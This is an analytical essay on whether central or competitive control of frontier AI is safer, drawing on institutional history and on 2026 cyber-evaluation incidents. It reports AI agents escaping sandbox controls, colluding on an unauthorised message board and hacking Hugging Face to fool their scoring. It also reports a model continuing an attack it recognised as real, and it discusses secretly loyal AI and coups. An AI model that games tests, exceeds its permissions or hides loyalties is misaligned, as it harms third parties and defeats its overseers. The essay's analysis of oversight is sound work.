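Competing developers can release too much even when none of them is greedy or in a hurry. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider a group of people who all want the common good and can each take an action that affects everyone. If each follows their own judgement, the action will be taken more often than is best for the group. The person who acts tends to be the one who most overestimates the benefits.

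*Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) compares this with the winner's curse at auctions, where the highest bidder may have paid too much because everyone else thought the item was worth less. If five developers estimate the value of a release with independent, normally distributed errors, the most optimistic one overestimates it by 1.16 standard deviations on average. Experienced bidders allow for this by bidding below their own estimate. Developers could similarly release a system only if it still looked safe after they had discounted their own optimism.

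Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg propose a principle of conformity, which discourages people from acting alone on something that others in the same position have decided against. A central controller would enforce this by law, but developers could also agree to a vote. The essay *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* objects that acting without general consent has more often been beneficial than harmful, and notes that the three philosophers concede that history does not clearly support their principle. The objection is strong for new ideas and ordinary inventions, which society can usually abandon if they turn out badly. It is much weaker for a release that nobody can undo, because a long record of recoverable experiments is little evidence of how such a release would turn out.

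The curse also requires that several developers be able to release the same dangerous system. If only the leader has it, the others have no decision to make until they catch up. According to Epoch AI's figures for 2026, the leading companies are at most months apart, so several would often face the same decision within a short time.

### Independence under a common employer

A central controller can therefore be less likely than competing developers to release a dangerous system if its reviewers are independent. This benefit shrinks quickly as the reviewers become more likely to make the same mistakes. If the two reviewers share one judgement half the time and judge independently otherwise, the chance of releasing a dangerous system is 5.5 percent, more than half the risk with a single reviewer.

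Reviewers who work for the same project could make the same mistakes for several reasons. They may rely on test results from the same staff, so that a faulty test misleads them all. They may have learned the same theory of what makes AI dangerous and so overlook the same possibilities. They may also expect a veto to damage their careers, which would make them all most reluctant to use it when the project's leaders most want to go ahead.

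Reviewers' errors can also be correlated because the same person appointed them. Sah and Stiglitz (1986), in *Managerial quality in centralized versus decentralized economic systems*, found that the quality of managers varies more over time when appointments are centralised, because one good or bad appointer affects so many posts. Suppose a good head appoints reviewers who wrongly approve 2 percent of dangerous systems, a bad head appoints reviewers who approve 18 percent, and each kind of head is equally likely. The average reviewer still errs 10 percent of the time. The chance that two reviewers both approve a dangerous system rises modestly, from 1 percent if they were appointed independently to 1.6 percent if the same head appointed both. Under a bad head it is 3.2 percent, and the public may not know which kind of head it has.

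Reviewers who share an employer can still be independent. They can run their own tests, come from different research traditions and hold posts that do not depend on their verdicts. The project could measure their independence by planting 100 known flaws in test systems. Two independent reviewers who each missed 10 flaws would miss about one in common. If they missed eight in common, the second reviewer would be adding very little. However, the people who plant the flaws can only include dangers they have already thought of. The test also lacks the pressure of a real decision, and reviewers who disagree freely about planted flaws may still both give in when a veto would make the project lose its lead.

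### One project and several lines of research

A related criticism is that a single project will back a single research approach. Sah and Stiglitz reason that if one bureau makes all the decisions and rejects an idea, nobody uses it, whereas in a market another firm may take it up. Adam Thierer relies on the same point in his case against nationalisation.

The Manhattan Project shows that a single project doesn't have to choose one approach. In 1942 its leaders didn't know which way of making bomb material would work, so they paid for several at once. They built plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, for three ways of enriching uranium, and reactors at Hanford, Washington, to make plutonium, an alternative bomb material. By 1945 the three enrichment plants were working in sequence, each further enriching uranium from the one before.

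The project also studied two ways of setting off a bomb. In 1944 its scientists found that plutonium from the reactors would not work in the simpler gun design, which fires one piece of material into another. A smaller group had already been investigating implosion, which squeezes the material from all sides, and the project moved most of its effort there. If the leaders had funded only the gun design, the plutonium programme would have had no workable design when the problem appeared.

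By the management test, a narrow research programme is an implementation flaw, because leaders who admitted their ignorance and had a large budget avoided it. But the Manhattan Project did drop the gas centrifuge during the war, and centrifuges later became the standard way to enrich uranium. A separate rival might have kept working on them. Even so, centrifuges needed years of further work after the war to become practical, so dropping them may have been right given the deadline.

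Concentrated funding may have narrowed research on fusion energy. Public funders spent decades mainly on the tokamak, a doughnut-shaped magnetic reactor, and some critics blame this for slow progress. Others answer that fusion needed better magnets and materials, and that funders pooled their money because the problem was hard. If they are right, the difficulty caused both the centralisation and the slow progress.

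A central AI project could copy the Manhattan Project by pursuing several approaches at once, but that would leave less computing power for one very large training run. Its leaders might resist dividing their computing power if they were racing China. Having several companies does not guarantee variety either. The leading developers all train large neural networks in much the same way, first on text and then with rewards for good answers. If that method has a hidden flaw, all their models will probably share it.

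### Four companies and one contractor

In 2026, AI models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google broke into real computer systems while the companies were testing how well the models could attack computers. The models were supposed to attack only simulated targets. The incidents are a good test of the idea that many developers provide many independent checks, because these four companies compete closely and decide separately how to test their models.

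OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with software tools) in the company's research systems got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet. In July they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Many were trying to cheat on a test that some of them could not solve. OpenAI had switched off some of the safeguards it uses in its products to measure what the models could do.

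The Anthropic cases arose differently, from a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside contractor that ran the test environment. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that its models broke into the systems of three organisations from that environment. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, when in fact they did. The earliest incident happened in April, and neither company noticed anything until late July.

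Pardesi and Dey (2026), in *Meta AI model accesses internet to hack into a company*, report that Meta disclosed its case on 5 August and also blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular. Irregular told them it was the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" that Anthropic had reported. Google confirmed its case in September. Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, reports that Gemini had broken into three companies' systems in May, and that Irregular now described the breaches at all four developers as one issue.

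That description includes OpenAI but not the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI also had incidents in Irregular's environment, and Dubach notes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that the company called them separate from the Hugging Face case.

| Case | Test environment | How the developer learned of it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Hugging Face | OpenAI's own | Its own alert on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face had announced the intrusion |
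| OpenAI, other incidents | Irregular's | Irregular says it told the developers concerned in late July |
| Anthropic | Irregular's | Its own review, which began on 23 July after OpenAI's announcement |
| Meta | Irregular's | Irregular says it told the developers concerned in late July |
| Google | Irregular's | Irregular says it told the developers concerned in late July |

Irregular's mistake caused a common-mode failure. If each developer had an independent 10 percent chance of such a fault, all four would have it only once in 10,000 cases. Because they shared a contractor, a fault at one was likely to occur at the others too. The four companies were like the two reviewers in the model who always err together, even though they had no common employer.

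Constantin concludes that the Irregular cases are mainly about managing a supplier and provide little evidence about what the models can do. That fairly explains how the models reached the internet, but it leaves out what they did afterwards. In all four runs of one test, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 identified the target in its written reasoning as a real company's system and continued the attack. A newer Anthropic model stopped when it reached the same conclusion. Anthropic warns against inferring a trend from three uncontrolled incidents.

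An essay in Breakthrough Journal, by two writers who say they are not AI experts, also treats the Hugging Face attack as an ordinary engineering failure. It cites training that rewarded cheating, an insecure test environment and disabled safeguards. Better practice could improve all three, so on this account the attack was an implementation flaw. But METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, had documented dozens more incidents of similar behaviour across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Similar training methods may be causing this behaviour, which would make it a shared-cause failure.

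A single national project that relied on Irregular for all its tests would have been exposed to the same mistake. The project, like each of the four companies, could have avoided it by checking for itself that the test machines were offline. The Irregular cases are therefore little evidence for or against central control, but they are strong evidence that the number of developers is a poor measure of the number of independent checks.

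### What outsiders noticed

Hugging Face found the intrusion into its systems without help from OpenAI. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, Hugging Face said that its automated monitoring had spotted the attack and that it did not know which AI model was responsible. OpenAI's security alert came on 19 July, and the company connected its agents to the attack the next day. Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026) adds that when OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel the stolen credentials, it learned that Hugging Face had already done so.

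OpenAI had seen earlier signs. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June and that the staff on duty saw no need to stop the test. Another team had noticed related behaviour in late May, but the leaders who handled a security incident on 5 July did not know how significant it was. OpenAI had more than one internal check, but in practice they did not work together as a veto.

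The attack on Hugging Face supports the critics' claim that outsiders catch what insiders miss, but it gives less support to the claim that those outsiders have to be rival developers. Hugging Face was a victim with good monitoring and a strong reason to investigate, and a central AI project would also have victims if its models escaped. Outsiders can also miss things. Anthropic says the two affected organisations it had reached by the end of July had not noticed the intrusions. In one of its cases, the only outsiders who had limited the damage were the operators of a public software registry, whose automated security removed a malicious package about an hour after a Claude model published it. By then the package had run on 15 real systems.

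A polyarchy is well suited to raising alarms. If five outside groups each independently have a 30 percent chance of noticing a problem, there is an 83 percent chance that at least one will (1 − 0.7^5). A false alarm usually takes up some investigators' time, whereas wrongly judging a system safe may lead to deaths. This suggests requiring several people to agree before a release and letting any one of them trigger an investigation. A central project could adopt both rules if it let outsiders see enough to raise the alarm.

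Outsiders also need tools that the developer does not control. Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with commercial frontier models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because the evidence contained real attack commands. It then ran Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2 on its own computers. Under a worldwide monopoly that published no weights, the investigators would have needed the controller's permission to use a capable model to investigate the controller's own agents. Better practice, such as giving vetted security teams access in advance, could help. Hugging Face does not present its experience as an argument against safeguards.

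Rivals did help at one point, as critics of central control would predict. OpenAI's announcement of the Hugging Face attack led Anthropic to review 141,006 test runs for similar problems, and Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on the day the review began. On 27 July it told Irregular what it had found. Irregular says it informed the other developers in late July, so Anthropic's review may be how Meta and Google learned of their own cases.

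A single controller might have found the same faults faster, because it could have ordered a review of every test without waiting for a competitor's announcement, but it would also have had less reason to tell anyone. Competition did not bring quick disclosure either. In early August, Martin (2026, *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*) asked Irregular whether other clients were affected, and its spokesperson would not go into details. If Irregular's account is right, Google had known about its case for about seven weeks before confirming it in September.

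The evidence from government testers is thinner. Attack of the Fanboy's *Meta says AI hacked another company's systems during testing* reports that the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests frontier models, found models attempting cyberattacks with fake human profiles. Anthropic replied that the tests did not represent its production models, and OpenAI made a similar objection. AISI's finding shows that a public body can uncover worrying behaviour in competing companies' models, but not that the companies had missed it.

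METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on AI safety, investigated the Hugging Face attack afterwards and explained much of what the agents had done. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reports that about 1,200 agents shared an unauthorised message board and that 700 of them joined the attack. Their most common reason was to learn how the automatic scoring worked so they could fool it. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices, according to METR's text of the report (2026), and took no payment from the company.

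OpenAI had asked the outsiders to examine only 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That left out the behaviour in May and June, when OpenAI's staff first saw warning signs, and the later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. The agreement also excluded the company's safeguards and the quality of its internal investigation. The outsiders could therefore explain why the agents attacked but not assess why OpenAI had failed to stop them.

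A LessWrong commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* blamed OpenAI for these restrictions and asked for the kind of access that the National Transportation Safety Board has after an American plane crash, by law if necessary. METR has asked companies to record such incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate the worst, or at least review the company's own investigation. Either arrangement would work with one developer or several, but with only one, investigators would have no comparable company whose records could help them judge whether the developer's explanation was plausible.

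## Safeguards that the controller can remove

Reviewers with a veto and investigators with legal access protect the public only while the head of the project has to put up with them. Critics doubt that this would last, and their reasoning is the best case for calling abuse of power a built-in defect of central control:

1. A single project will have capabilities that no outside body can match.
2. An outsider who wants to enforce a limit on the project needs comparable capabilities, or control of something the project depends on.
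3. Whoever commands the project can repeal safeguards that exist only as policy.
4. At some point, repeal will benefit that person.

The critics conclude that the safeguards will not last, even if the project starts with excellent practice.

The conclusion does not quite follow from the four steps. Step 1 rules out outsiders with comparable capabilities, but it still leaves outsiders who control something the project needs, such as its money, electricity or staff. The critics also need the premise that an advanced enough project would depend on nobody. Much of the disagreement is about whether that could become true.

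Hadshar and Davidson write in their note for Forethought that the rules for a single project could forbid it to pay for lobbying or invest in media companies, and require it to be open about its capabilities and risk analyses. But they point out that such limits would be "a matter of policy, not competitive survival", and so easier to reverse.

### Promises that nobody can enforce

Daron Acemoglu's *Why Not a Political Coase Theorem?* (2003) explains why powerful people find it hard to make believable promises. The Coase theorem holds that people who can bargain freely and enforce their contracts will reach an efficient outcome, whoever has the legal rights at the start. If it applied to politics, a ruler whose policies cost the public more than they brought him would accept a payment to change them. Acemoglu argues that such bargains tend to fail because no court can enforce them against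 the ruler.

A legislature might offer the head of an AI project ten billion dollars to hand over control in five years. If it pays upfront, the head can keep both the money and the project. If it promises to pay after the handover, the head has to trust it to pay someone who no longer has any power, which it will have little reason to do. The deal can fail even if both sides are sincere when they make it, because each expects the other's interests to change.

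The same reasoning applies to safeguards. Let b be what the head of a project gains by removing one, c the penalty that others would try to impose, and p the chance that they would succeed. A self-interested head keeps the safeguard while p × c is greater than b. If the gain is 10 and the penalty 50, the safeguard is secure as long as the chance of punishment stays above 20 percent. As the project becomes stronger than the courts and the legislature, p falls, and b probably rises because unlimited control of a stronger project is worth more. The head might then remove a safeguard they had obeyed for years, even if their opinion of it had not changed.

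Acemoglu and the political scientist James Robinson had already used this idea in 2000 to explain why European elites in the nineteenth century gave poorer men the vote. The elites could have promised to spend more on the poor instead, but they could have broken that promise once the danger of revolution passed. With the vote, poorer men could defend their gains at the next election. If this is right, a ruler makes a lasting commitment by giving some power away. For an AI project, that would mean dividing control.

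### England after 1688

Some rulers have bound themselves successfully. In *Constitutions and Commitment* (1989), Douglass North and Barry Weingast studied how the English Crown became a trustworthy borrower. The Stuart kings had forced subjects to lend them money, and in 1672 Charles II suspended repayments to his bankers. After the revolution of 1688 the Crown could no longer raise taxes without Parliament, and from the early eighteenth century the king could no longer dismiss judges at will.

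Lenders responded, and government debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697. The interest rate on it fell from 14 percent in the early 1690s to 3 percent by the 1730s. The Crown had less freedom than before but far more money for its wars with France. *Institutional Reforms, Financial Development and Sovereign Debt* (Sussman and Yafeh, 2006) disputed how quickly this worked, finding that British borrowing costs stayed high for decades after 1688 and moved with wars and political instability.

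Even on the favourable reading, outside pressure helped keep the Crown to its promises. Parliament controlled the taxes the Crown needed, and the king's opponents had overthrown two monarchs in forty years. The English case refutes the claim that limits on a ruler never last, but it supports step 2, because the limits lasted while other people controlled something the ruler needed. A legislature that voted on an AI project's budget every year would have similar power over the project, but that power would weaken if the project began to earn income by selling AI services.

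The benefit that persuaded the Crown may not persuade the head of an AI project either. A king who wanted loans gained by being trustworthy, and so would a project that still needed investors, customers or allies. But a project that could produce most of what it wanted with its own AI systems would gain much less from being trustworthy.

### What outsiders could match or withhold

A single project's lead over everyone else would depend on its reach. An American project would have a Chinese rival, so step 1 might be false worldwide. But China would have no authority to enforce American law and might not mind seeing it broken. A foreign rival could deter the project's leaders from trying to dominate other countries without stopping them from seizing power at home.

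American courts and legislators could use open-weight models, which in 2026 are about half a year behind the best closed ones. These models may be good enough to search documents for signs of misconduct, since an auditor doesn't always need to be as capable as the organisation it audits. But if AI systems start to speed up AI research, a half-year lag could mean a very large difference in capability.

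In a December 2025 interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi, Hadshar suggested the more direct remedy of ensuring that several branches of government have access to the best AI systems. The project could cut them off if they only had access over the internet, but if they had copies of the weights and their own chips, it could only refuse to supply the next model. They would then fall behind over months instead of losing access in a day, which would give them time to respond.

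Overseers also need a way to check the tools they are given. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, a guide for people choosing a career, imagines a government council that takes charge of all American AI development. The leading company supplies the council's security systems and AI advisers. When the president wants to block the company's merger with a competitor, the council's economic models predict disaster, and he gives up. The company has biased the advice in its own favour, but too subtly for less advanced models to detect. An overseer who relies on the project for information has little independence, and a plan for central control would have to deal with that weakness. The story illustrates the problem but is not evidence that it would happen.

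Outsiders might do better by controlling what the project needs. A chip supplier could refuse further deliveries, but the project could keep using its existing chips for years. Cutting off the electricity would work within minutes if somebody was willing to do it and nobody stopped them. So even a government with physical control over the project would need people to carry out its orders.

### Which rules the head can repeal

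Step 3 is too simple. The head of a project can cancel an internal policy but not an act of Congress, and even a president needs a majority in Congress to change the law. A head who cannot repeal a rule may still get round it, such as by appointing friends to the board or telling it very little. 80,000 Hours worries that people in authority could remove safeguards that had become inconvenient. This is more plausible for a secret project, where voters and judges would struggle to find out about the change.

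Competition itself depends on policy, which is another reason to qualify Hadshar and Davidson's contrast between the two. A government that can repeal the safeguards on a single project can also let its AI companies merge, or take them over itself. But several companies with their own shareholders, lawyers and AI systems could fight a takeover, whereas after a merger nobody would have the same means or motive to fight the repeal of a safeguard. This protection fails if the companies' owners are happy to sell.

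Competition also enforces only what customers want and can observe. It gives a company a strong reason to sell good models, but not necessarily to keep a burdensome promise about safety. In February 2026, Anthropic weakened its pledge to pause development when it had several close rivals. Hadshar and Davidson's argument is therefore convincing about access to AI, but much less convincing about caution in building it.

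### The American nuclear monopoly

From July 1945 until the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949, the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons. It did not use them to dominate the world, which is evidence against the view that unrivalled power always leads to abuse. In 1946 the American government proposed, in the Baruch Plan, to give up its bombs once an international authority had working controls. The Soviet Union refused. When Soviet forces blockaded West Berlin in 1948, President Truman supplied the city by air. That summer he also turned down the military's request for custody of the bombs and left them with a civilian commission.

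Truman had other options. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, for example, argued at the time for threatening the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control of atomic weapons. Critics of central control have to explain why the American government did not follow such advice while it was the only one with those weapons.

Part of the answer is that the monopoly gave the United States less power than one might expect. *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* describes power as the ability to get the outcomes one wants, even when others resist. By that standard, American power was limited. The country had 13 bombs in 1947 and 50 in 1948. In May 1949 a committee of officers under General Hubert Harmon concluded that the planned atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities would not by itself force a surrender or seriously hinder the Soviet army's advance into western Europe. Truman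 also needed the support of Congress, allied governments and a public that had just been through a war.

The American government was less careful to keep its promises to a partner that could not enforce them. Roosevelt and Churchill agreed in 1943 that neither country would use the bomb against a third country without the other's consent, and in 1944 that they would keep working together after the war. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 ended almost all of that cooperation, partly because most members of Congress had never heard of the agreements. In January 1948 Britain, which needed American aid, gave up its right of consent.

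The nuclear monopoly therefore counts against step 4 as a general rule, because it shows that leaders with an unmatched weapon can restrain themselves. It is weaker evidence about a lasting monopoly of AI, because AI systems might do much of the work of running a country, which bombs cannot do. The nuclear monopoly also lasted only four years, and it ended because a rival caught up.

Four years may be too short to test a claim about what will happen "at some point". If the head of a project has a 3 percent chance each year of removing an essential safeguard, the chance that it goes within five years is 14 percent (1 − 0.97^5), and within twenty years 46 percent (1 − 0.97^20). But if the yearly chance starts at 3 percent and halves every year, as it might if people got used to the rule and built other institutions around it, the total stays below 6 percent however long the project lasts. These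 figures are invented, but they show that critics have to establish that the temptation to remove the safeguard will persist or grow, not just that the head will sometimes be tempted. A defender could reply that a central project should be temporary, though someone would then have to make its head dissolve it on time.

### Rulers who need fewer people

A project that depended on nobody would be far-fetched without AI. Even dictators have needed soldiers to obey them, officials to carry out their orders and workers to pay taxes. In *These Parchment Barriers*, whose title is James Madison's phrase for limits on power that exist only on paper, Dean Ball cites David Hume's remark that rulers have nothing but opinion to support them. Ball, who works at OpenAI but wrote the piece in his own name, thinks states may soon be able to replace soldiers and police with autonomous systems, automate much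 of the bureaucracy, and draw revenue from data centres instead of people's wages. Citizens would then have much less bargaining power.

80,000 Hours notes that the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak. A successor that did most of its work with AI could have far fewer employees able to refuse an order or resign.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, identify three conditions that would make it easier for a small group to seize power:

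- **Loyalty to leaders:** an institution replaces its staff with AI systems that obey its leaders instead of the law.
- **Secret loyalty:** AI systems appear to serve everyone while covertly serving one person or group.
- **Exclusive access:** only a few people can use the AI capabilities that would help most in a coup.

An AI workforce that obeys one person, secret loyalties and exclusive access to AI reinforce one another. According to the summary of Forethought's *AI-enabled coups*, the greatest danger of secret loyalties comes from leaders within AI projects. A chief executive whose AI workforce obeyed nobody else could have it build the same loyalty into the next generation of systems without any other human knowing. The armed forces might later adopt systems descended from these. A single project with no competitors would make both exclusive access and undiscovered loyalties more likely.

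Davidson and his co-authors recommend setting rules on the legitimate use of AI, enforcing them with technical measures, and giving several actors the means to prevent a coup. Rules alone could be repealed. Technical measures, such as training AI to obey the law rather than its owner, would be harder to undo quietly, but whoever controls training could still train a replacement. Only the third recommendation would leave other people able to resist after the head has decided to remove a safeguard, because it divides power.

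Some of this danger would exist under distributed control too. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies, states and cultures have served people largely because they could not function without them. Competition would push companies and governments to replace people with AI, since any that held back would lose to their rivals. If so, citizens could lose their bargaining power even with many developers and no coup. The loss of human cooperation as a check on power would then be a shared-cause failure, and competition might even speed it up. Under central control, however, no other organisation would have AI systems good enough to resist.

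Existing checks might hold. 80,000 Hours observes that mature democracies almost never have coups, and that nearly everyone has an interest in preventing one, including most people who are powerful now and could lose out to a rival. AI might also make governments more transparent. But the record of mature democracies comes from a time when coups required many human helpers, so it is weak evidence about coups that don't require them. No AI project has yet been able to do without human staff.

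### How likely such a takeover is

*Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026), a pseudonymous article published in Forethought's newsletter in November 2026, puts the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future at about 23 percent. The estimate assumes that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, arrives this century, and that somebody has solved the alignment problem, so that AI systems reliably do what the people in control of them intend.

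These conditions lower the overall probability. Someone who gave superintelligence an 80 percent chance of arriving this century, and alignment a 50 percent chance if it did, would arrive at about 9 percent (0.8 × 0.5 × 0.23). The same person would also be giving a 40 percent chance to a future in which superintelligence exists and nobody can reliably control it, so the lower figure is not reassuring.

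The author says that the ranges are wide and that the figures combine gut estimates with a simple model whose inputs are more detailed gut estimates. The model can make the guesses consistent, but it can't make them more accurate than the judgement behind them. The estimates are useful mainly for comparing routes to a takeover.

Most of the risk involves a head of government. The two largest routes are an autocracy that overtakes the democracies in AI, and an elected leader who joins forces with a leading AI company. Routes led by a company head account for only about 8 percent, mainly because the company's own government, which the company does not control, could see it becoming too powerful and has the means to stop it. A national project would weaken that check by bringing the company and the government together.

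Defenders of central control can use the same estimates. If a merged American project lengthened the lead over China, it might make the autocratic route less likely and the route through an elected leader more likely. The 23 percent is a total for the future as a whole, so it does not show which effect is larger. To use it against centralisation, one would need to estimate each route twice, once for a single project and once for several.

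### OpenAI's board and the restructuring

OpenAI is the best-known AI developer to have set up a check on its own leaders and then had to operate under it. It began as a nonprofit in 2015. In 2019 it created a company that could raise money from investors, but capped their returns and left the nonprofit's board in charge, with the power to dismiss the chief executive.

The board used that power on 17 November 2023 to remove Sam Altman. It said he had not been consistently candid with it, but gave few details. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offered jobs to Altman and any colleagues who wanted to follow him. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned and reinstated him. Within five days OpenAI had announced his return, and three of the four directors who had voted him out were leaving the board.

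This may not have been a dispute about safety. The law firm WilmerHale, which reviewed the events for OpenAI, concluded in March 2024 that the cause was a breakdown in trust, not concern about product safety. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, later said that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. In either case, the board had the legal authority to dismiss him but could not make the dismissal last.

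A second change took longer. In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to become a public benefit corporation, a business with a stated public purpose, that the nonprofit would no longer control. It gave up that part of the plan in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. In October it completed a revised version, which removed the cap on investors' returns. Gill Whitehead explains in *The IPO wave will enshrine the AI gods' control over the future* that the nonprofit foundation now owns 26 percent of the company and can still appoint and remove its directors. But the two boards deliberately share many members, many of whom joined after Altman's reinstatement, so the foundation's directors would largely be supervising themselves.

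The attorneys general also secured a role for the foundation's Safety and Security Committee, which can order the company to halt a release. One of its members is Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's main AI agency. In the lectures published as *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), he said that AI developers should probably slow down now. He was speaking for himself, but at least one committee member will evidently disagree with the industry in public.

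The limits that survived had outside support. OpenAI dropped the profit cap, which investors disliked and no outside authority insisted on keeping. It kept the nonprofit's formal control after two states with authority over the restructuring intervened. This fits step 2 well, and it shows that in 2025 a leading AI developer still depended on the approval of public officials who had no frontier AI of their own.

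| Test | What happened at OpenAI | Whom it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrence | The company appointed new directors after the crisis, and a year later it proposed to end the nonprofit's control | The critic, weakly |
| Management | The old board explained itself badly, and a better-prepared one might have won | Neither |
| Degree | One company offers no comparison between more and less concentrated control | Neither |
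| Division | The nonprofit kept its formal control where state officials shared authority over the outcome | The critic, weakly |
| Mechanism | The steps that led to Altman's return are well documented, but they include a job offer from another company | The defender |
| Cost | The dismissal did not survive the threat of losing the staff, and the profit cap gave way to the need for capital | The critic |

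OpenAI clearly meets only the cost test, and that result is hard to apply to a single project because OpenAI had competitors. The employees' threat was credible because Microsoft was ready to hire them. Staff at the only project in the country would have had no comparable employer, so the board might have been able to wait. OpenAI also needed enormous sums from investors to keep up with its rivals, which gave it a reason to remove the cap. A state-funded monopoly would not have had that reason.

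The employees were also a check on power, but they used their power to restore Altman as chief executive. If AI systems that answered to the board had replaced them, Altman would not have had that support. If the systems had answered to him, the board would have had no hope of removing him. A board supervising a single national project could therefore be stronger than OpenAI's was in 2023, as long as the project needed public money and its head did not command the AI systems doing the work.

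## Bad news that does not reach the people in charge

A board can dismiss a chief executive or stop a training run only if somebody tells it what is going wrong. Critics argue that concentrated control reduces the flow of this information. The more power the head of a project has, the less willing people are to report problems to them, and the fewer people outside the project can discover those problems. If so, even a well-meaning head with good judgement would make bad decisions.

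### Why a powerful head may hear less

The economist Ronald Wintrobe described the dictator's dilemma in *The Political Economy of Dictatorship* (1998). People who fear a ruler hide what they think of him, so he cannot know how much support he has, and frightening them more only makes them hide it better. Wintrobe's dictators therefore also buy loyalty by paying supporters more than they could earn elsewhere. That may win real support, but it is less likely to make supporters candid, because someone with an overpaid job has more to lose by annoying the ruler. The head of an AI project has milder powers, such as deciding who gets promoted and whose experiments get computing time. But if the project is the only one in the country, an engineer who loses a job there may have to leave the field.

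Bad news also gets lost on its way up through management. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each manager passes on a piece of bad news 80 percent of the time. A report that must pass through five managers reaches the top 33 percent of the time (0.8^5), and a second, independent route of the same length raises that to 55 percent. This counts against centralising only if a central project has more levels of management than a competing company. Merging several developers would probably add levels, but large companies already have many.

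Secrecy keeps out critics as well as spies, and it can keep a project's own staff from recognising a danger. The physicist Richard Feynman recalled that wartime workers at Oak Ridge were storing enriched uranium in ways that could have started a chain reaction, because the army had not told them what the material could do. The Los Alamos laboratory sent Feynman to insist on explaining the danger, the officers in charge agreed, and the plant changed its methods. This was an implementation flaw, since the army fixed it without giving up any control. But the fix depended on a visitor from another part of the project noticing the problem in time.

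The leaders of a body that both promotes and regulates a technology may choose not to investigate a danger even when they hear about it, because success brings budgets and prestige now, while an accident may never happen. Private developers that test their own models have the same conflict of interest.

Friedrich Hayek's *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) explains why a centre would lack information even if every subordinate were honest. Much useful knowledge is about particular circumstances, such as a machine that stands idle half the day, and statistics compiled for a planner leave it out. Prices let people act on such knowledge without reporting it to a planner. If tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and manufacturers use less of it without knowing why the price rose.

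Hayek's argument is strong on which AI products people want. It is weaker on safety, because a model's price does not reflect a small chance that it will harm strangers unless the law makes the developer pay for that harm. Each competing company is also run from its own centre, so the argument gives the head of any AI developer, central or not, a reason to let the people who run tests stop a test without asking permission.

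### Whether good organisation can prevent accidents

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some technologies will have serious accidents however well people run them, because their parts interact in unexpected ways and trouble spreads before anyone can stop it. Backup systems help less than they should because they add more parts that can interact. Perrow also thought that people on the spot must be free to improvise when parts interact unexpectedly, but that fast-spreading trouble requires strict central control. He doubted that an organisation could provide both. If frontier AI is a technology of this kind, some of its accidents will be shared-cause failures.

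High reliability theory gives more reason for hope. Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and other researchers at Berkeley studied organisations that seemed to avoid disasters in dangerous work, including aircraft carriers and air traffic control. They found that these organisations had leaders who put safety first, built in duplication deliberately, trained constantly and made a habit of learning from mistakes. On a carrier, senior officers make most decisions in quiet periods, but during busy flight operations the people who know most take over, and a junior sailor can stop a landing. This suggests that one organisation can combine central and local control.

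The political scientist Scott Sagan tested the two theories on American nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He chose a case that should have been hard for Perrow's theory, since the armed forces had money, discipline and no accidental nuclear explosions on record. He then searched military records for near-disasters.

During the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, a guard at an air base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear, and raised an alarm. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, faulty wiring set off the wrong signal, and pilots ran to their nuclear-armed interceptors believing that war had begun. An officer drove onto the runway to stop them.

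In 1968 a bomber carrying four hydrogen bombs crashed near the early-warning radar at Thule, Greenland. The bomber was there so that, if the radar went silent, its crew could tell commanders whether the cause was an attack or a fault. If it had hit the radar station, commanders could have mistaken the crash for an attack. Scott Sagan, who studied this and other nuclear weapons accidents, also found that military commands explained away or concealed their mistakes, which kept others from learning about them.

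Sagan concluded that the evidence favoured Perrow. La Porte objected that high reliability researchers had described how certain organisations work and had never promised perfect safety. Near misses are also ambiguous, because somebody or something stopped each one. Sagan showed that a disciplined organisation can hide its errors from itself. The main weakness of his study as evidence about central control is that he had no less centralised arsenal for comparison, so it does not show that centralisation was the cause.

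### Challenger and Columbia

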